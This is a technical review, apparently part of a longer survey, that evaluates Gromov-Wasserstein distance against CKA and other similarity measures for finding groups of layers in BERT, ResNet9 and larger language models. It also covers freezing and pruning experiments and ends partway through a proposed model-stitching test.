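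The RSM result is the most interesting, because training placed c₁, c₂ and c in the last layers of each block. On this network, RSM seems to follow the known functions better than GW does, even though it is the simpler measure. This may be because GW can reassign inputs, but the authors ran every method with its default settings, which may scale distances differently. They also judged the maps by eye. Since the right grouping of Model L's layers is known, they could have clustered the layers with each measure and counted how many were in the right group.

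### Numbers arranged on a circle

Gao and colleagues offer another explanation for the smaller distances in Model E, which is that it may work with angles and convert them to whole numbers only near the end. Networks trained on modular addition often do this. As *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) describes, they tend to place the numbers 0 to P − 1 around a circle, with number i at

$$\left(\cos\frac{2\pi i}{P},\ \sin\frac{2\pi i}{P}\right).$$

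Adding two numbers then means adding their angles, and counting past P − 1 brings the angle back to the start, just as it brings the remainder back to 0.

If Model E stores c₁ this way, both of the tests that Gao and colleagues used would tend to miss it. They describe their linear probe as a linear regression. Suppose a layer places the 59 values of c₁ in order around one circle, so that position determines c₁ exactly. A linear regression of c₁ on the two coordinates still leaves about 39% of the variance unexplained, because c₁ drops from 58 to 0 between neighbouring points. GW with a one-hot target does even worse. After division by the mean, the squared distance from this circle to c₁ is 0.22, compared with 0.017 for the unstructured layer, so GW would rank a layer that encodes c₁ exactly far behind one with no structure.

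The angle explanation is easy to test. A linear probe trained to predict the cosine and sine of 2πc₁/59 would detect the circle if there is one. Gao and colleagues don't report such a probe. It isn't obvious that one would succeed, because the chained sums change modulus twice and adding angles doesn't turn a circle for modulus 59 into one for modulus 31.

Researchers have disagreed about what networks compute even for ordinary modular addition. Earlier work described two algorithms, Clock and Pizza, and linked Clock to networks with learned attention and Pizza to networks with uniform attention. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, argue that both kinds of network implement the same algorithm. They treated the joint activity of all the neurons in a representation as a single surface, compared these surfaces across hundreds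 of circuits, and found equivalent shapes in both kinds of network. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) supports a similar view with evidence from individual neurons. In a Pizza network with modulus 59, a neuron that responds strongly to one number also responds to numbers about four away. Each cluster of neurons uses a different spacing to narrow down the answer, and together the clusters identify it. A Clock network shows the same pattern.

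This is some of the better evidence that similar geometry can go with a similar algorithm. But the researchers first worked out which neurons belonged together, and they were comparing solutions to the same task, whereas a GW map of a whole network starts without either advantage.

### Programs written by hand

The later tests of similarity measures against known algorithms use measures other than GW. The closest of these is in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, where Sun and Toneva (2026) wrote the algorithms themselves and so didn't have to infer what a trained network had learned. The task is to decide whether a list of 10 numbers contains each of the numbers 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six programs and converted each into a transformer. Four of the programs sort the list and check the result, and two count to detect duplicates. They then generated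 100 variants of each transformer, with different architectures and weights but the same algorithm, all at least 96% accurate.

Their score, congruity, uses the variants to measure how much representations differ when the algorithm stays the same. It takes a network, a variant of that network and a network from another program, and tests whether the first network's representations are closer to the variant's or to the other program's. Closeness is how well a linear map can turn one set of activations into the other. The score is 1 if the variant is closer about half the time, as expected when the two programs are equivalent, and 0 if the variant is always closer.

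Networks running the same program scored high. Different sorting programs averaged 0.43 with one another, and sorting programs averaged 0.01 with counting programs. The score therefore distinguished individual programs and was higher for more closely related ones. Earlier researchers had traced by hand the circuits that trained language models use to complete sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to". On this task, scores averaged 0.73 and 0.92 within the two model families and 0.13 between them, in line with the earlier finding that each family uses its own circuit.

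These results support representation similarity in general more than GW. Sun and Toneva compare whole networks instead of successive layers, and their measure matches each input to itself. But the GW experiments could use their baseline by training Model L from several random starts and checking whether the outputs of block 1 in different copies are closer to one another than to the outputs of block 2. Without such a comparison, it is unclear how large the GW distance between two layers can be when they hold the same result.

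Other researchers start from a network's weights rather than its activations. *When Are Two Networks the Same?* (Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque et al., 2026) argues that measures based on a network's behaviour can't detect mechanisms that the chosen inputs never trigger. It proposes a similarity score calculated from the weights, for a class of networks it calls tensor-based models. *Learning to Compare Neural Representations from Parameterized Computation Graphs* (Lin, Herbst and Jegelka, 2026) trains a second network to predict from the weights how similar two layers' activations will be. The training targets are scores such as CKA, so the method has the same limits as those scores, and the paper notes that different computations may produce the same geometry. The objection about untriggered mechanisms matters less for modular sums, where a researcher can run all 3,481 inputs, than for language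 models, where any set of inputs is a tiny sample of the possible ones.

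## Layer maps of trained language and vision models

Gao and colleagues next applied the GW distance to networks trained for ordinary tasks. Nobody knows the intermediate functions of these networks, so there is no correct grouping to check a map against. Researchers can still compare the map with maps from other measures, a map from an untrained copy of the network, and the pattern the architecture alone would produce.

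### BERT before and after fine-tuning

The main example is BERT-base, a 12-block model from 2018 with about 110 million parameters, which is small by current standards. Gao and colleagues trained the model further (fine-tuned it) to classify texts as positive or negative, using Yelp reviews for one task and SST2, a collection of sentences from film reviews, for the other. After one pass through the data, the model reached 97.87% accuracy on Yelp and 92.4% on SST2. The maps cover only the outputs of the 12 blocks, so each has 66 pairs.

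Before fine-tuning, the Yelp map is nearly uniform. Gao and colleagues find this unsurprising because the model's accuracy at that point is 49.3%, about the same as guessing. But this accuracy is weak evidence about the blocks, because pre-trained BERT has no trained output layer for sentiment and would score near chance regardless of what its blocks computed. Gao and colleagues also mention earlier findings that the early and middle blocks capture syntax and meaning. If different blocks do handle these, the uniform map doesn't show it.

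After fine-tuning on Yelp, blocks 1 to 8 still resemble one another. The first large change comes at block 9, and blocks 10 to 12 form a group. Gao and colleagues also ran spectral clustering, which links similar blocks more strongly and then divides the blocks where the links are weakest. It put blocks 1 to 8 in one group and blocks 9 to 12 in another. Users of this method normally choose the number of groups themselves, so the result is better evidence of where the boundary lies than of how many groups there are.

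On SST2 the first major difference comes later, at blocks 10 and 11, and block 12 forms its own group. In their pruning experiment, however, the same researchers count only the last two blocks as mostly different. Two readings of a boundary from a coloured table can easily differ by one block.

Repeating the Yelp training with three random seeds gave somewhat different distances but much the same groups. All three runs appear to have started from the same pre-trained weights, so they suggest that fine-tuning this BERT is stable, but they are not evidence that a BERT pre-trained from scratch would develop the same groups.

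### Distances during training and in sparse models

Gao and colleagues also drew maps at several points during fine-tuning on Yelp. By iteration 300, only the last block had begun to differ from the others. In the maps for iterations 3,000 and 15,000, blocks 9, 10 and 11 began to differ from the rest. The mean GW distance over all pairs of blocks grew slowly at first and then quickly, as accuracy on test reviews rose and the training loss fell.

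They compare this to grokking, in which a network's accuracy on new data jumps long after it has learned its training data almost perfectly. The resemblance is loose, because fine-tuning used each review only once and the GW distance grew while BERT's training loss was still falling.

The sparse models make it harder to treat the mean distance as a sign of learning. Pruning removed 25%, 70% or 95% of the weights in three further versions of BERT. Their later blocks remain distinct from the earlier ones, but the distances shrink as sparsity increases. Accuracy on Yelp hardly changes, at 96.31%, 97.53% and 96.22%, so the sparsest model does the task almost as well as the dense one despite much smaller distances between its blocks. Accuracy drops more on SST2, to 84.4% at 95% sparsity.

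### Larger distances or a new shape

Gao and colleagues don't mention rescaling their distances, so the late blocks could stand out merely because fine-tuning spread the reviews further apart.

There is good evidence that fine-tuning spreads points apart. In *A Closer Look at How Fine-tuning Changes BERT*, Zhou and Srikumar (2021) measured the gaps between groups of examples with different labels. As they fine-tuned BERT-base, the gap between each label's group and its nearest neighbour in the last block grew overall. In one task from their earlier paper, *DirectProbe* (2021), which involved classifying the roles of prepositions, the smallest gap in the last block grew more than fivefold, from 0.778 to 4.231.

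But the increase was uneven. Zhou and Srikumar found that the groups moved in different directions and by different amounts, although they largely kept their relative positions. Fine-tuning therefore changes both size and shape, and an unscaled GW distance mixes the two, as a simple example shows.

Suppose that a large set of reviews are all a distance of 1 apart in an early block. In a later block, they form two equally large and very tight groups, positive and negative, a distance of 4 apart. Half of all pairs now have distance 0 and half have distance 4, so the squared GW distance between the blocks is

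$$\tfrac12(1-0)^2+\tfrac12(1-4)^2 = 5.$$

The root-mean-square distance has grown from 1 to 2.83. By Mémoli's lower bound, this growth alone makes the squared GW distance at least 3.3. If we divide each distance matrix by its mean, the squared GW distance falls to 1, all of which comes from the grouping.

BERT brings each token's vector back to a standard scale at the end of every block, which limits how much the distances between reviews can grow because vectors get longer. The distances can still grow when vectors that pointed in nearly the same direction start to point in different directions.

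Growth can't explain everything, because CKA, which ignores uniform scaling, also shows groups in the fine-tuned models. The histograms of distances can't separate a change in size from a change in shape, but they show how abrupt the change was. The KL divergence between the histograms of successive blocks, which is zero for identical histograms, never exceeded 0.11 in pre-trained BERT but reached 1.58 at block 9 after fine-tuning. Redrawing the maps with rescaled distances would show how much of the rise in GW is due to size and how much to shape, and would take little extra computation.

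### Other measures on the same models

On Yelp, CKA produced groups similar to those in the GW map, but with more variation within each. The cosine and ordinary Wasserstein distances gave fainter groups, and the Euclidean distance gave even fainter ones. Gao and colleagues saw no clear groups with RSA, RSM, augmented GW, the multi-scale intrinsic distance or canonical correlation analysis, which finds combinations of neurons in two layers whose combined activations rise and fall together. On SST2, RSA and CKA both showed groups, but the second group was larger than in the GW map.

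They take the clearer blocks as evidence that GW works better. But they judged clarity by eye, and GW could give clearer maps for reasons unrelated to accuracy. For example, their GW values are squared, which adds contrast, while RSM as they describe it is an unsquared norm.

GW can match an input in one block to a different input in another, which could also smooth the map. If the early blocks rearrange the reviews without changing the shape of the whole set, they look more alike under GW than under RSM. This may be happening in BERT, where most of the nearest neighbours that Gao and colleagues checked changed from block to block.

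CKA had revealed such groups of layers three years before the GW proposal. Phang, Liu and Bowman (2021), in *Fine-Tuned Transformers Show Clusters of Similar Representations Across Layers*, fine-tuned three relatives of BERT on 12 tasks, including Yelp and SST2. In two of them, RoBERTa and ALBERT, almost every task produced an early group and a late group. One 24-layer ALBERT divided into roughly its first 10 and last 14 layers. Before fine-tuning, its layers only became gradually less similar the farther apart they were.

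Phang and colleagues also compared each fine-tuned model with its original version. The early layers still resembled the original layers, but most of the later ones resembled no layer of the original model. Comparing the two models shows more directly where fine-tuning changed the representations than a map of one model does.

The third model, ELECTRA, had no clear groups on most tasks and only faint ones on a few, including Yelp and SST2. A transformer can therefore learn a sentiment task without forming clear groups. Phang and colleagues suspect that the difference comes from pre-training. RoBERTa and ALBERT learned to fill in missing words, while ELECTRA learned to detect replaced words.

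Phang and colleagues took the similarity of the later layers as a sign that many of them add little, whereas Gao and colleagues think most of the fitting to the task happens in them. Both could be partly right if the large change occurs at the boundary where this group begins and the remaining blocks mostly pass the result on. Deciding between these interpretations requires experiments that freeze or remove layers.

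### ResNet9 and a photograph of a ship

The vision example is ResNet9, a small image classifier made mostly of convolutional layers, which slide small filters across an image. Gao and colleagues trained it on CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small colour photographs in 10 classes, and reached 91.63% accuracy. They see three or four groups of layers in the network's GW map. The layers change gradually in the RSA, RSM and CKA maps. Augmented GW shows large changes only in the last few layers, and the multi-scale intrinsic distance shows no clear pattern.

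Unlike the arithmetic experiments, this experiment used a copy of the network with random weights as a control. The copy's maps have no clear groups, so the architecture alone is unlikely to explain the groups in the trained network.

Gao and colleagues interpreted the groups by looking at how a photograph of a ship appears in each layer. GW changes noticeably after the third convolution, where the ship's outline becomes less distinct, and around the fifth, where it almost disappears. It also changes a lot at the last convolution. RSA, RSM and CKA change at many more layers. Gao and colleagues call the match between GW and the pictures strong evidence that the groups are meaningful.

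That conclusion is too strong for one image judged by eye. A blurred outline shows that a layer has discarded spatial detail, which need not coincide with the start of a new function. The number of channels, or filtered copies of the image, also changes from 128 to 256 at the fifth convolution and from 256 back to 128 at the last. Training might make larger changes at these points for reasons that have little to do with separate functions. If the network refines its representation a little at every layer, the gradual maps from CKA and RSA are more accurate.

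### Similarity that comes from adding updates

In a transformer, layers can look alike even if each does something different, because every block adds its output to the residual stream. *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth*, by Gahtan, Galil and Bronstein, works out how much linear CKA similarity this produces.

Let f₁, f₂ and so on be the updates that successive blocks add, and let the stream after block i be

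$$h_i = f_1 + f_2 + \dots + f_i.$$

Suppose the updates are uncorrelated with one another but all have the same covariance matrix Σ, which records how the coordinates of an update vary together across inputs. The covariance matrix of hᵢ is then iΣ. If i is less than j, the covariance between hᵢ and hⱼ is also iΣ, because they have only the first i updates in common. Linear CKA between the two is therefore

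$$\mathrm{CKA}(h_i,h_j)=\frac{\|i\Sigma\|^2}{\|i\Sigma\|\,\|j\Sigma\|}=\frac{i}{j}.$$

In a network of 12 blocks, the outputs of blocks 11 and 12 have a CKA of 0.92, although block 12's update is unrelated to everything before it. The outputs of blocks 1 and 2 have a CKA of only 0.5. A map of such a network would show a patch of similar layers at the end, even though all the blocks behave the same way.

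Gahtan and colleagues summarise a whole CKA map in a single number, the effective depth. They define it through a weighted sum over layer separations, which simplifies to

$$D_{\text{eff}}=\frac{L^2}{\sum_{i,j}\mathrm{CKA}(h_i,h_j)},$$

where L is the number of layers. This is one divided by the average value in the map. It equals 1 if all the layers are identical by CKA and L if they are all unrelated. With uncorrelated updates, the sum is L(L+1)/2, so the effective depth is

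$$\frac{2L}{L+1}.$$

This value is always below 2. A 32-layer model with completely unrelated updates has an effective depth of 1.94, which does not mean that it uses only two of its layers.

The effective depths of 16 language models ranged from 1.08 to 2.30. All but one fell below the reference value, by 21 to 44%, mainly because the updates in real models are correlated. For every model, a more detailed reference that included the measured correlations predicted an effective depth even lower than the observed one.

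Training can raise or lower the average CKA in a layer map. In Llama-3.1-8B, the average is about 0.89 with random weights and 0.68 after training, so training made the layers less alike. In Qwen3.5-2B, it rises from about 0.66 to 0.93. A high average similarity between layers therefore doesn't prove that training built a group of layers with a shared function.

A small experiment supports the view that the residual stream causes much of the similarity. Gahtan and colleagues trained 12-layer models to predict the next character in Shakespeare's works, multiplying the residual stream by a factor γ at each step before adding the new output. Reducing γ from 1 to 0.75 left the effective depth about the same. With γ at 0.5 or 0.25, the layers became less alike, but these models learned little more than how often each character occurs.

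These results matter when blocks are interpreted as stages. *CAST* (2025), for example, divides transformer layers into phases of feature extraction, compression and specialisation, and treats boundaries in a CKA map as confirmation that the phases perform fundamentally different operations. Subtracting the pattern expected from accumulation first would make the argument stronger.

Accumulation does not explain the BERT maps, though. If the updates are equal and unrelated and the stream is very wide, the typical distance between inputs grows in proportion to the square root of the number of blocks. Without rescaling, the unsquared GW distance between neighbouring blocks would then be largest at the start, proportional to 0.41 between blocks 1 and 2 and to 0.17 between blocks 8 and 9. But the jump in fine-tuned BERT comes late. BERT also rescales its running sum after every step, which removes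 this steady growth and gives no reason to expect a jump at block 9.

Gahtan and colleagues know of no reference formula for GW like 2L/(L+1). One is hard to derive because GW depends on the full set of distances and on the best coupling, while linear CKA depends only on covariances, which add. A formula for GW would also have to account for the width of the stream and the distribution of the updates. If the updates are independent draws from a normal distribution and the stream is very wide, the rescaled GW distance is close to zero for all pairs of layers, while CKA, given enough inputs, still follows i/j. Until there is a formula, the most practical reference is a GW map of the same network with random weights.

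### GW and CKA in larger language models

Gahtan and colleagues ran their pilot comparison of GW and CKA on three language models, all larger than BERT-base, using 256 passages and rescaled distances. They averaged each passage's activations over its tokens and calculated rank correlations over all pairs of layers. The last column below, which is calculated from their figures but is not in their paper, gives the partial correlation between GW and CKA after accounting for how far apart the layers are.

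| Model | GW and CKA | GW and layer separation | CKA and layer separation | GW and CKA, allowing for separation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M | −0.86 | 0.45 | −0.48 | −0.82 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.68 | 0.54 | −0.89 | −0.52 |
| OLMo-2-7B | −0.47 | 0.44 | −0.82 | −0.21 |

In Pythia-410M, GW and CKA agree closely about which layers are alike. In OLMo-2-7B, they agree mostly because both measures score nearby layers as more similar than distant ones. This may be because OLMo's layers are all very similar by CKA (0.87 on average across the map), which leaves only small differences to rank.

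Because the distances were rescaled, a uniform increase in size can't explain why GW grows with separation, so the shape of the activation set must change with depth in these models. The correlations don't show whether it changes gradually or mainly at a few boundaries, so the pilot neither confirms nor contradicts the kind of grouping found in BERT.

### A few dominant inputs

Block structure can also come from a small share of the inputs. Google Research had reported large blocks of similar layers in the CKA maps of very wide or deep image classifiers, and also in those of smaller networks trained on less data. A follow-up paper, *On the Origins of the Block Structure Phenomenon in Neural Network Representations* (Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith, 2022), investigated the cause.

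They started from the principal components of the activations. The first principal component is the direction along which a layer's activations vary most, and each image has a score for its position along that direction. Inside a block, the first component accounts for most of the variation. As its share approaches 100%, linear CKA approaches

$$\langle u_1, u_1' \rangle^2,$$

where u₁ and u₁′ are the lists of all the images' scores in the two layers, each scaled to length 1. CKA is then high whenever the two layers give similar scores, even if they arrange the images differently in every other direction.

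A few images had scores orders of magnitude larger than the median. In one network, these dominant images all had blue backgrounds, and in another with the same architecture but a different random seed, they had white backgrounds. Plain blue images produced even larger activations in the first network than the photographs did. When Nguyen and colleagues left out the most dominant 10% of images, the block disappeared in all three training runs they examined. In one run, leaving out 1% was enough.

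The blocks therefore reflected a learned response to background colour rather than a shared stage of classification. When the researchers penalised any layer whose first component accounted for more than 20% of the variation, the blocks disappeared without a loss of accuracy.

Nguyen and colleagues didn't test GW, but outliers would affect it too. Suppose 1% of inputs lie 100 units from all the rest, which are about 1 unit from one another. About 2% of pairs join an outlier to an ordinary input, but these pairs contribute more than 99% of the sum of squared distances. Dividing the distances by their mean doesn't change this share. Two layers with the same number of outliers at the same distance will look similar under GW almost regardless of how they arrange the other 99% of inputs.

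The outliers can be different inputs in the two networks, because GW can match the blue images in one to the white images in the other. CKA between two such networks is low inside the blocks, but the GW distance could still be small. A simple check is to remove the inputs with the largest activation norms and see whether the groups remain.

That study concerned image classifiers trained on fairly small datasets, and its conclusions may not carry over to BERT. But language models have a related problem with dominant tokens. In some models, the first token of every text has an activation vector many times longer than usual, reaching about 310 times the usual length in Llama-3.1-8B. This one vector can still dominate an average over tokens, and its influence depends on the length of the text.

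Gahtan and colleagues found that such tokens can change their results considerably. When they used only the second token of each text, Llama's effective depth went from 24% to 41% below the reference. Gemma-3-12B, the only model above the reference, went from 17% above it to 34% below when they scaled every token's vector to the same length before averaging. They report no such checks for the GW comparison, which includes Llama-3.1-8B.

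### Cosine similarity within one transformer

All of the BERT maps compare the outputs of successive blocks, where a measure that works without shared coordinates is least needed. The main evidence on this point is *Tracing Representation Progression*, in which Jiang, Zhou and Zhu compared cosine similarity with CKA in DeiT-S, a vision transformer with 384 coordinates in every layer.

They subtracted the mean activation from each layer, calculated the cosine between each image's activations in two layers, and averaged over images. The average cosine with the last layer rose with depth in much the same way as CKA. Rotating the activations from layer to layer would have lowered the cosine but left CKA unchanged, so the agreement suggests that there was little rotation.

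Jiang and colleagues tested whether residual connections were responsible by training nine-layer networks, with and without them, to recognise handwritten digits. The two measures agreed in the networks with residual connections. In the others, CKA could be high while the cosine was low and the final classifier performed poorly on the earlier layers. They regard this as a failure of CKA, but a classifier fitted to one set of coordinates will also fail on a rotated copy that holds the same information. The result therefore shows that the coordinates changed, not that CKA measured the shape incorrectly.

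Their cosine maps also suggest that layer groups can change with the training data, even when the architecture stays the same. In DeiT-S trained on CIFAR-10, the later layers formed a plateau of high similarity. When the same architecture was trained on ImageNet, a much larger set of images with 1,000 classes, similarity fell steadily as layers got farther apart, with no plateau.

The case for cosine similarity is weaker in large language models. Gahtan and colleagues calculated effective depth with both CKA and cosine similarity for seven models. When converted back into average similarities, their figures are fairly close in Qwen3.5-9B (0.82 for CKA and 0.76 for cosine) but far apart in OLMo-2-1B (0.88 and 0.46).

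Accumulation alone can't explain why the cosine is lower than CKA in OLMo-2-1B. For equal, unrelated updates in a wide stream, the cosine between layers i and j is about √(i/j), which is higher than the CKA of i/j. The model's layers could be rotating the activations, in which case a measure that ignores rotation is useful even within one residual stream. A few dominant directions could also have inflated CKA. Removing the largest principal components and recalculating both measures would help to tell these explanations apart.

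## Tests that freeze or remove layers

A layer map records a network's activations as it runs. A patch of similar layers can mean that the blocks share a function, that they pass on a result from an earlier block, or that the residual stream makes them look alike. Changing the network and measuring the effect on its output can help separate these explanations. If removing a block changes none of the answers, the block wasn't necessary for those inputs, whatever its activations looked like.

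An intervention without further training shows what this particular network relies on, although later blocks may fail only because they receive unfamiliar activations. If the researcher trains the network afterwards, other blocks can take over the missing work, so the test shows what a network needs in order to learn the task.

### Freezing the early blocks of BERT

In the GW map of BERT fine-tuned on Yelp, blocks 1 to 8 look alike and the first large change comes at block 9. Gao and colleagues reasoned that if the model adapts to the task mostly from block 9 onwards, training only those blocks should work nearly as well as training all 12. To test this, they froze the earlier blocks of pre-trained BERT and trained the rest along with a classification layer.

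| Blocks trained | Accuracy on Yelp | Change from the row above (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1–12 | 97.87% | |
| 8–12 | 97.47% | −0.40 |
| 9–12 | 97.43% | −0.04 |
| 10–12 | 97.19% | −0.24 |
| 11–12 | 96.7% | −0.49 |
| 12 only | 93.11% | −3.59 |

Training only the last four blocks lowers the score by just 0.44 points, as the researchers predicted. They also stress that freezing block 9 causes six times the loss of freezing block 8. But freezing block 10 causes twice the loss of freezing block 9, and freezing block 11 accounts for three quarters of the total loss. The figures look more like an accelerating decline than a boundary at block 9.

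Such a decline would be unsurprising even if all the blocks were interchangeable, because each step removes a larger share of the blocks that can still learn. Going from five trainable blocks to four removes a fifth, while going from two to one removes half. The early differences are also small. If the test set had 38,000 reviews, like the standard Yelp sentiment benchmark, 0.04 points would be about 15 reviews, well within sampling error.

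A better control would keep the number of trained blocks at four and vary their position. BERT has nine runs of four consecutive blocks, and if the GW reading is right, blocks 9 to 12 should be the best run to train. Training the classification layer alone, with all 12 blocks frozen, would show how much of the 93.11% comes from training block 12.

Using another similarity measure to choose the frozen blocks would test whether GW adds anything. On Yelp, the comparison would probably not be informative, because CKA gives similar groups and would lead to much the same choice. SST2 is more promising, since RSA and CKA give a larger late group there than GW does, but Gao and colleagues report the freezing test only for Yelp.

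The practical benefit is also uncertain, because the boundary came from a map of a model whose blocks had all already been trained on Yelp. A map drawn early in training would have been misleading, since only the last block stood out at iteration 300, and training that block alone gives the worst result in the table. Gao and colleagues suggest reusing the boundary for other tasks, but in their own SST2 map it is later in the network.

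### Keeping only the first blocks

For their compression test, Gao and colleagues kept only the first n blocks of pre-trained BERT. They must then have fine-tuned the shortened networks, since the accuracies are far above those of pre-trained BERT. With four blocks, the network reached 97.86% on Yelp, compared with 97.87% for the full model. A classifier placed directly on the embeddings reached 60.3%.

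The results on SST2 are less orderly:

| Blocks kept | Accuracy on SST2 |
|---|---|
| 12 | 92.40% |
| First 8 | 90.25% |
| First 4 | 90.25% |
| First 2 | 91.86% |
| First 1 | 83.26% |
| None | 50.92% |

Two blocks do better than four or eight, which is odd but could be noise. The accuracies fit the standard SST2 validation set of 872 sentences, on which the difference between 91.86% and 90.25% is 14 sentences and the standard error of each accuracy is about one point. The gap of 0.54 points between two blocks and twelve is therefore too small to interpret. But the drop to 83.26% with one block is real. Gao and colleagues give this drop as 0.60% in their text, but the accuracies they report differ by 8.60 points, so 0.60% is probably a misprint.

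The test keeps four blocks for Yelp and two for SST2 because the last four and the last two blocks stand out in the respective GW maps. But it keeps the first four or two blocks and discards all the ones that stood out, so it takes only the number of blocks from the map.

One could defend this by arguing that the size of the late group estimates how much depth the task needs, wherever in the network that depth is. Two tasks are too few to establish this defense, which also differs from the claim that the late blocks form a unit with its own function. Testing three, five and six blocks on each task would be a start.

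The two experiments suggest that the position of the trained blocks matters little on Yelp. Training blocks 9 to 12 on top of eight frozen blocks gives 97.43%, while training a network with only the first four blocks gives 97.86%. The comparison isn't exact, because training the short network may also have updated its embeddings, but it counts against the idea that the task depends on something special about the late blocks.

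Keeping the lower layers was already a reasonable choice without a GW map. Sajjad, Dalvi and colleagues (2020) pruned BERT and two related models by up to 40% while keeping up to 98% of their performance, and found that the lower layers mattered most. Many different sets of blocks may also work for classification tasks. *Few Dimensions are Enough* (2025) fine-tuned BERT on the GLUE collection of language tasks and found that most of the tasks need only two or three dimensions of the output, and that the higher layers differ little in usefulness.

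A test that followed the map more closely would remove some of blocks 1 to 8, which look redundant, and keep blocks 9 to 12. *SGLP* (2024) takes this general approach, using CKA similarity between layers to partition a network and guide the removal of layers.

### Skipping layers in larger models

The pruning check in *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth* gives reason for caution about using similarity maps to decide which layers to remove. Gahtan and colleagues compared two ways of ranking layers. The first was Block Influence, which is 1 minus the cosine similarity between activations before and after a layer, so a layer that barely changes the direction of its input scores near zero. The second was the change in the network's effective depth, their CKA-based summary of the whole layer map, when a layer is left out.

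They then skipped the layers that each method ranked as most removable, without retraining, and measured perplexity on new text. A perplexity of 4.6 means that the model is as uncertain about the next token, on average, as if it were choosing among 4.6 equally likely ones. The results for Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers, were:

| Layers skipped | Perplexity, ranked by Block Influence | Perplexity, ranked by effective depth |
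|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.6 | 4.6 |
| 2 | 5.8 | 662 |
| 4 | 10.0 | 34,625 |
| 6 | 18.5 | 89,183 |
| 8 | 56.1 | 487,295 |

Llama's vocabulary has about 128,000 tokens, so guessing uniformly would give a perplexity of about 128,000. Removing eight layers chosen by effective depth raises the model's perplexity above that level.

The problem is more likely the summary of the whole map, which captures little of what one layer does to its input, than CKA itself. Across the models that Gahtan and colleagues studied, average Block Influence correlated at above 0.97 with 1 minus the average CKA between neighbouring layers. They present effective depth as a description of a whole model and explicitly not as a pruning method.

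Block Influence also has limits. Even with the better of the two rankings, removing two layers from the 16-layer OLMo-2-1B raised perplexity from 6.5 to 17.9, and removing six raised it to 2,021. Removing four layers raised perplexity by more than 10% in all eight models tested with Block Influence. BERT's ability to lose eight of its 12 blocks on Yelp is therefore weak evidence of how many layers a language model can lose without retraining.

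Block Influence may succeed partly because of where it removes layers. *Output-Aware Block Influence* (2026) reports that Block Influence generally avoids early blocks, whose removal harms performance. When it removed eight blocks, they were on average about 80% of the way through most models. Two other scores removed blocks at an average depth of about 16 or 17%, and performance collapsed sooner. Zyphra, an AI company, says that deeper layers are usually similar to one another and easier to drop, but that the final layer should never be dropped. Any test of GW should therefore include a comparison with a simple rule that removes late blocks other than the last.

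Gahtan and colleagues didn't use GW for pruning. One could build a local pruning score from the GW distance between a layer's input and output, but unlike Block Influence, it would ignore rotations. Suppose a block turns every activation by 90 degrees, so that (1, 0) becomes (0, 1). The GW distance across the block is zero, so the score would rank it as the safest block to remove. The cosine similarity between the block's input and output is also zero, so its Block Influence is 1, which marks it as a block to keep. Without the block, the rest of the network would receive every activation in the wrong orientation, unless someone retrained the network or inserted a compensating rotation.

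### Layer removal by ordinary transport distance

The closest experiment to removing layers by GW distance uses a version of the ordinary Wasserstein distance. *LaCoOT*, a 2025 conference paper by Quétu, Liao and colleagues, compares the sets of activations at the input and output of each block. Its measure projects both sets onto the line along which they differ most, sorts the projected points in each set and compares them in order.

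They added the average of this distance over all blocks, multiplied by a weight λ, to the training loss to discourage unnecessary changes between blocks. After training, they repeatedly replaced the block with the smallest distance with one that passes its input through unchanged. They checked accuracy after each replacement and stopped when it fell too far. On ResNet-18, an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10, this reduced arithmetic operations by 54% and lowered accuracy from 91.77% to 90.99%.

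Without the penalty (λ = 0), removing blocks at random could work better than removing those with the smallest transport distance. This result matters more for GW than the one with the penalty. Quétu and colleagues expected it, because ordinary training leaves blocks free to change the distribution of activations in ways that the task doesn't need. The distance became a useful guide to which blocks to remove only after they trained the network with the penalty.

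This evidence comes from a network with only four removable blocks. GW maps are usually drawn for networks trained without such a penalty. GW and this measure also share a possible source of error, since both can be zero when a block moves inputs into one another's places. Quétu and colleagues suggest GW as a possible extension for blocks whose input and output have different widths, where their distance isn't directly defined.

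Removing blocks can still hurt performance even with the penalty. In one test, an image generator with 28 blocks was fine-tuned and two of its blocks were removed. Its score on FID, a measure of image quality on which lower is better, was 56.2 with the penalty and 118.6 without it. The intact pre-trained model scored 2.9.

### Scoring similarity measures against behaviour

Researchers can also test which similarity measure best tracks differences in behaviour across many networks. Ding, Denain and Steinhardt set out this approach in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (2021). They argued that a measure should be sensitive only to changes that affect what a network can do. They tested CKA, versions of canonical correlation analysis and the Procrustes distance, but not GW. The measures had different weaknesses, and Procrustes, a classical baseline, did surprisingly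 well.

*ReSi* (2024) extended this to a benchmark of six tests and 24 measures on graph, language and vision models. Some tests check whether networks whose outputs differ more also have less similar representations. Others use groups of networks that should differ, such as those trained with different amounts of label noise, and check whether a measure can tell the groups apart. The 24 measures do not appear to include the GW distance.

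Adding GW to the ReSi benchmark would be straightforward in principle. *From Layers to Networks* (2026) tested its new measures, including some that combine several layers of each network, using ReSi's models, datasets and protocols. But most of the benchmark compares separate networks, so a good score would be only indirect evidence that GW finds functional boundaries inside one network.

*Hidden Activations are not Enough I* (2026) tested how much nine measures, including GW, respond to "teleportation", which changes a network's weights and hidden activations without changing its function. The GW program returned 0.0 for every pair of networks compared, which gave no usable result, so the paper counts only the other eight measures.

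The paper doesn't diagnose the failure but suggests a likely cause. The program used entropic regularisation with ε fixed at 0.01 and didn't rescale the distance matrices. Such solvers typically compute exp(−cost/ε). With ε at 0.01, a computer rounds this to zero for any cost above about 7.5, so every entry of the coupling can become zero, which makes the computed distance zero too. That would look like a perfect result in a test of whether a measure ignores harmless changes. A program should check that the coupling's rows and columns have the right sums before reporting a distance.

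### Designing a decisive test for GW

Model stitching offers a way to test GW more directly. *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations* argues that stitching reveals aspects of representations that CKA cannot. The same technique works inside one network. If the outputs of blocks i and j are similar up to an isometry, a rigid map should be able to replace everything the network does between them:

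1. Before any intervention, calculate the GW distance for every pair of block outputs, along with the mismatch under the fixed correspondence, CKA and cosine similarity. Use individual tokens as points, since later blocks need every token's vector.
2. On one set of texts, fit the rotation, reflection and shift that best carry each activation at block i to the same token's activation at block j. If the distances were rescaled, allow one overall scale factor as well.
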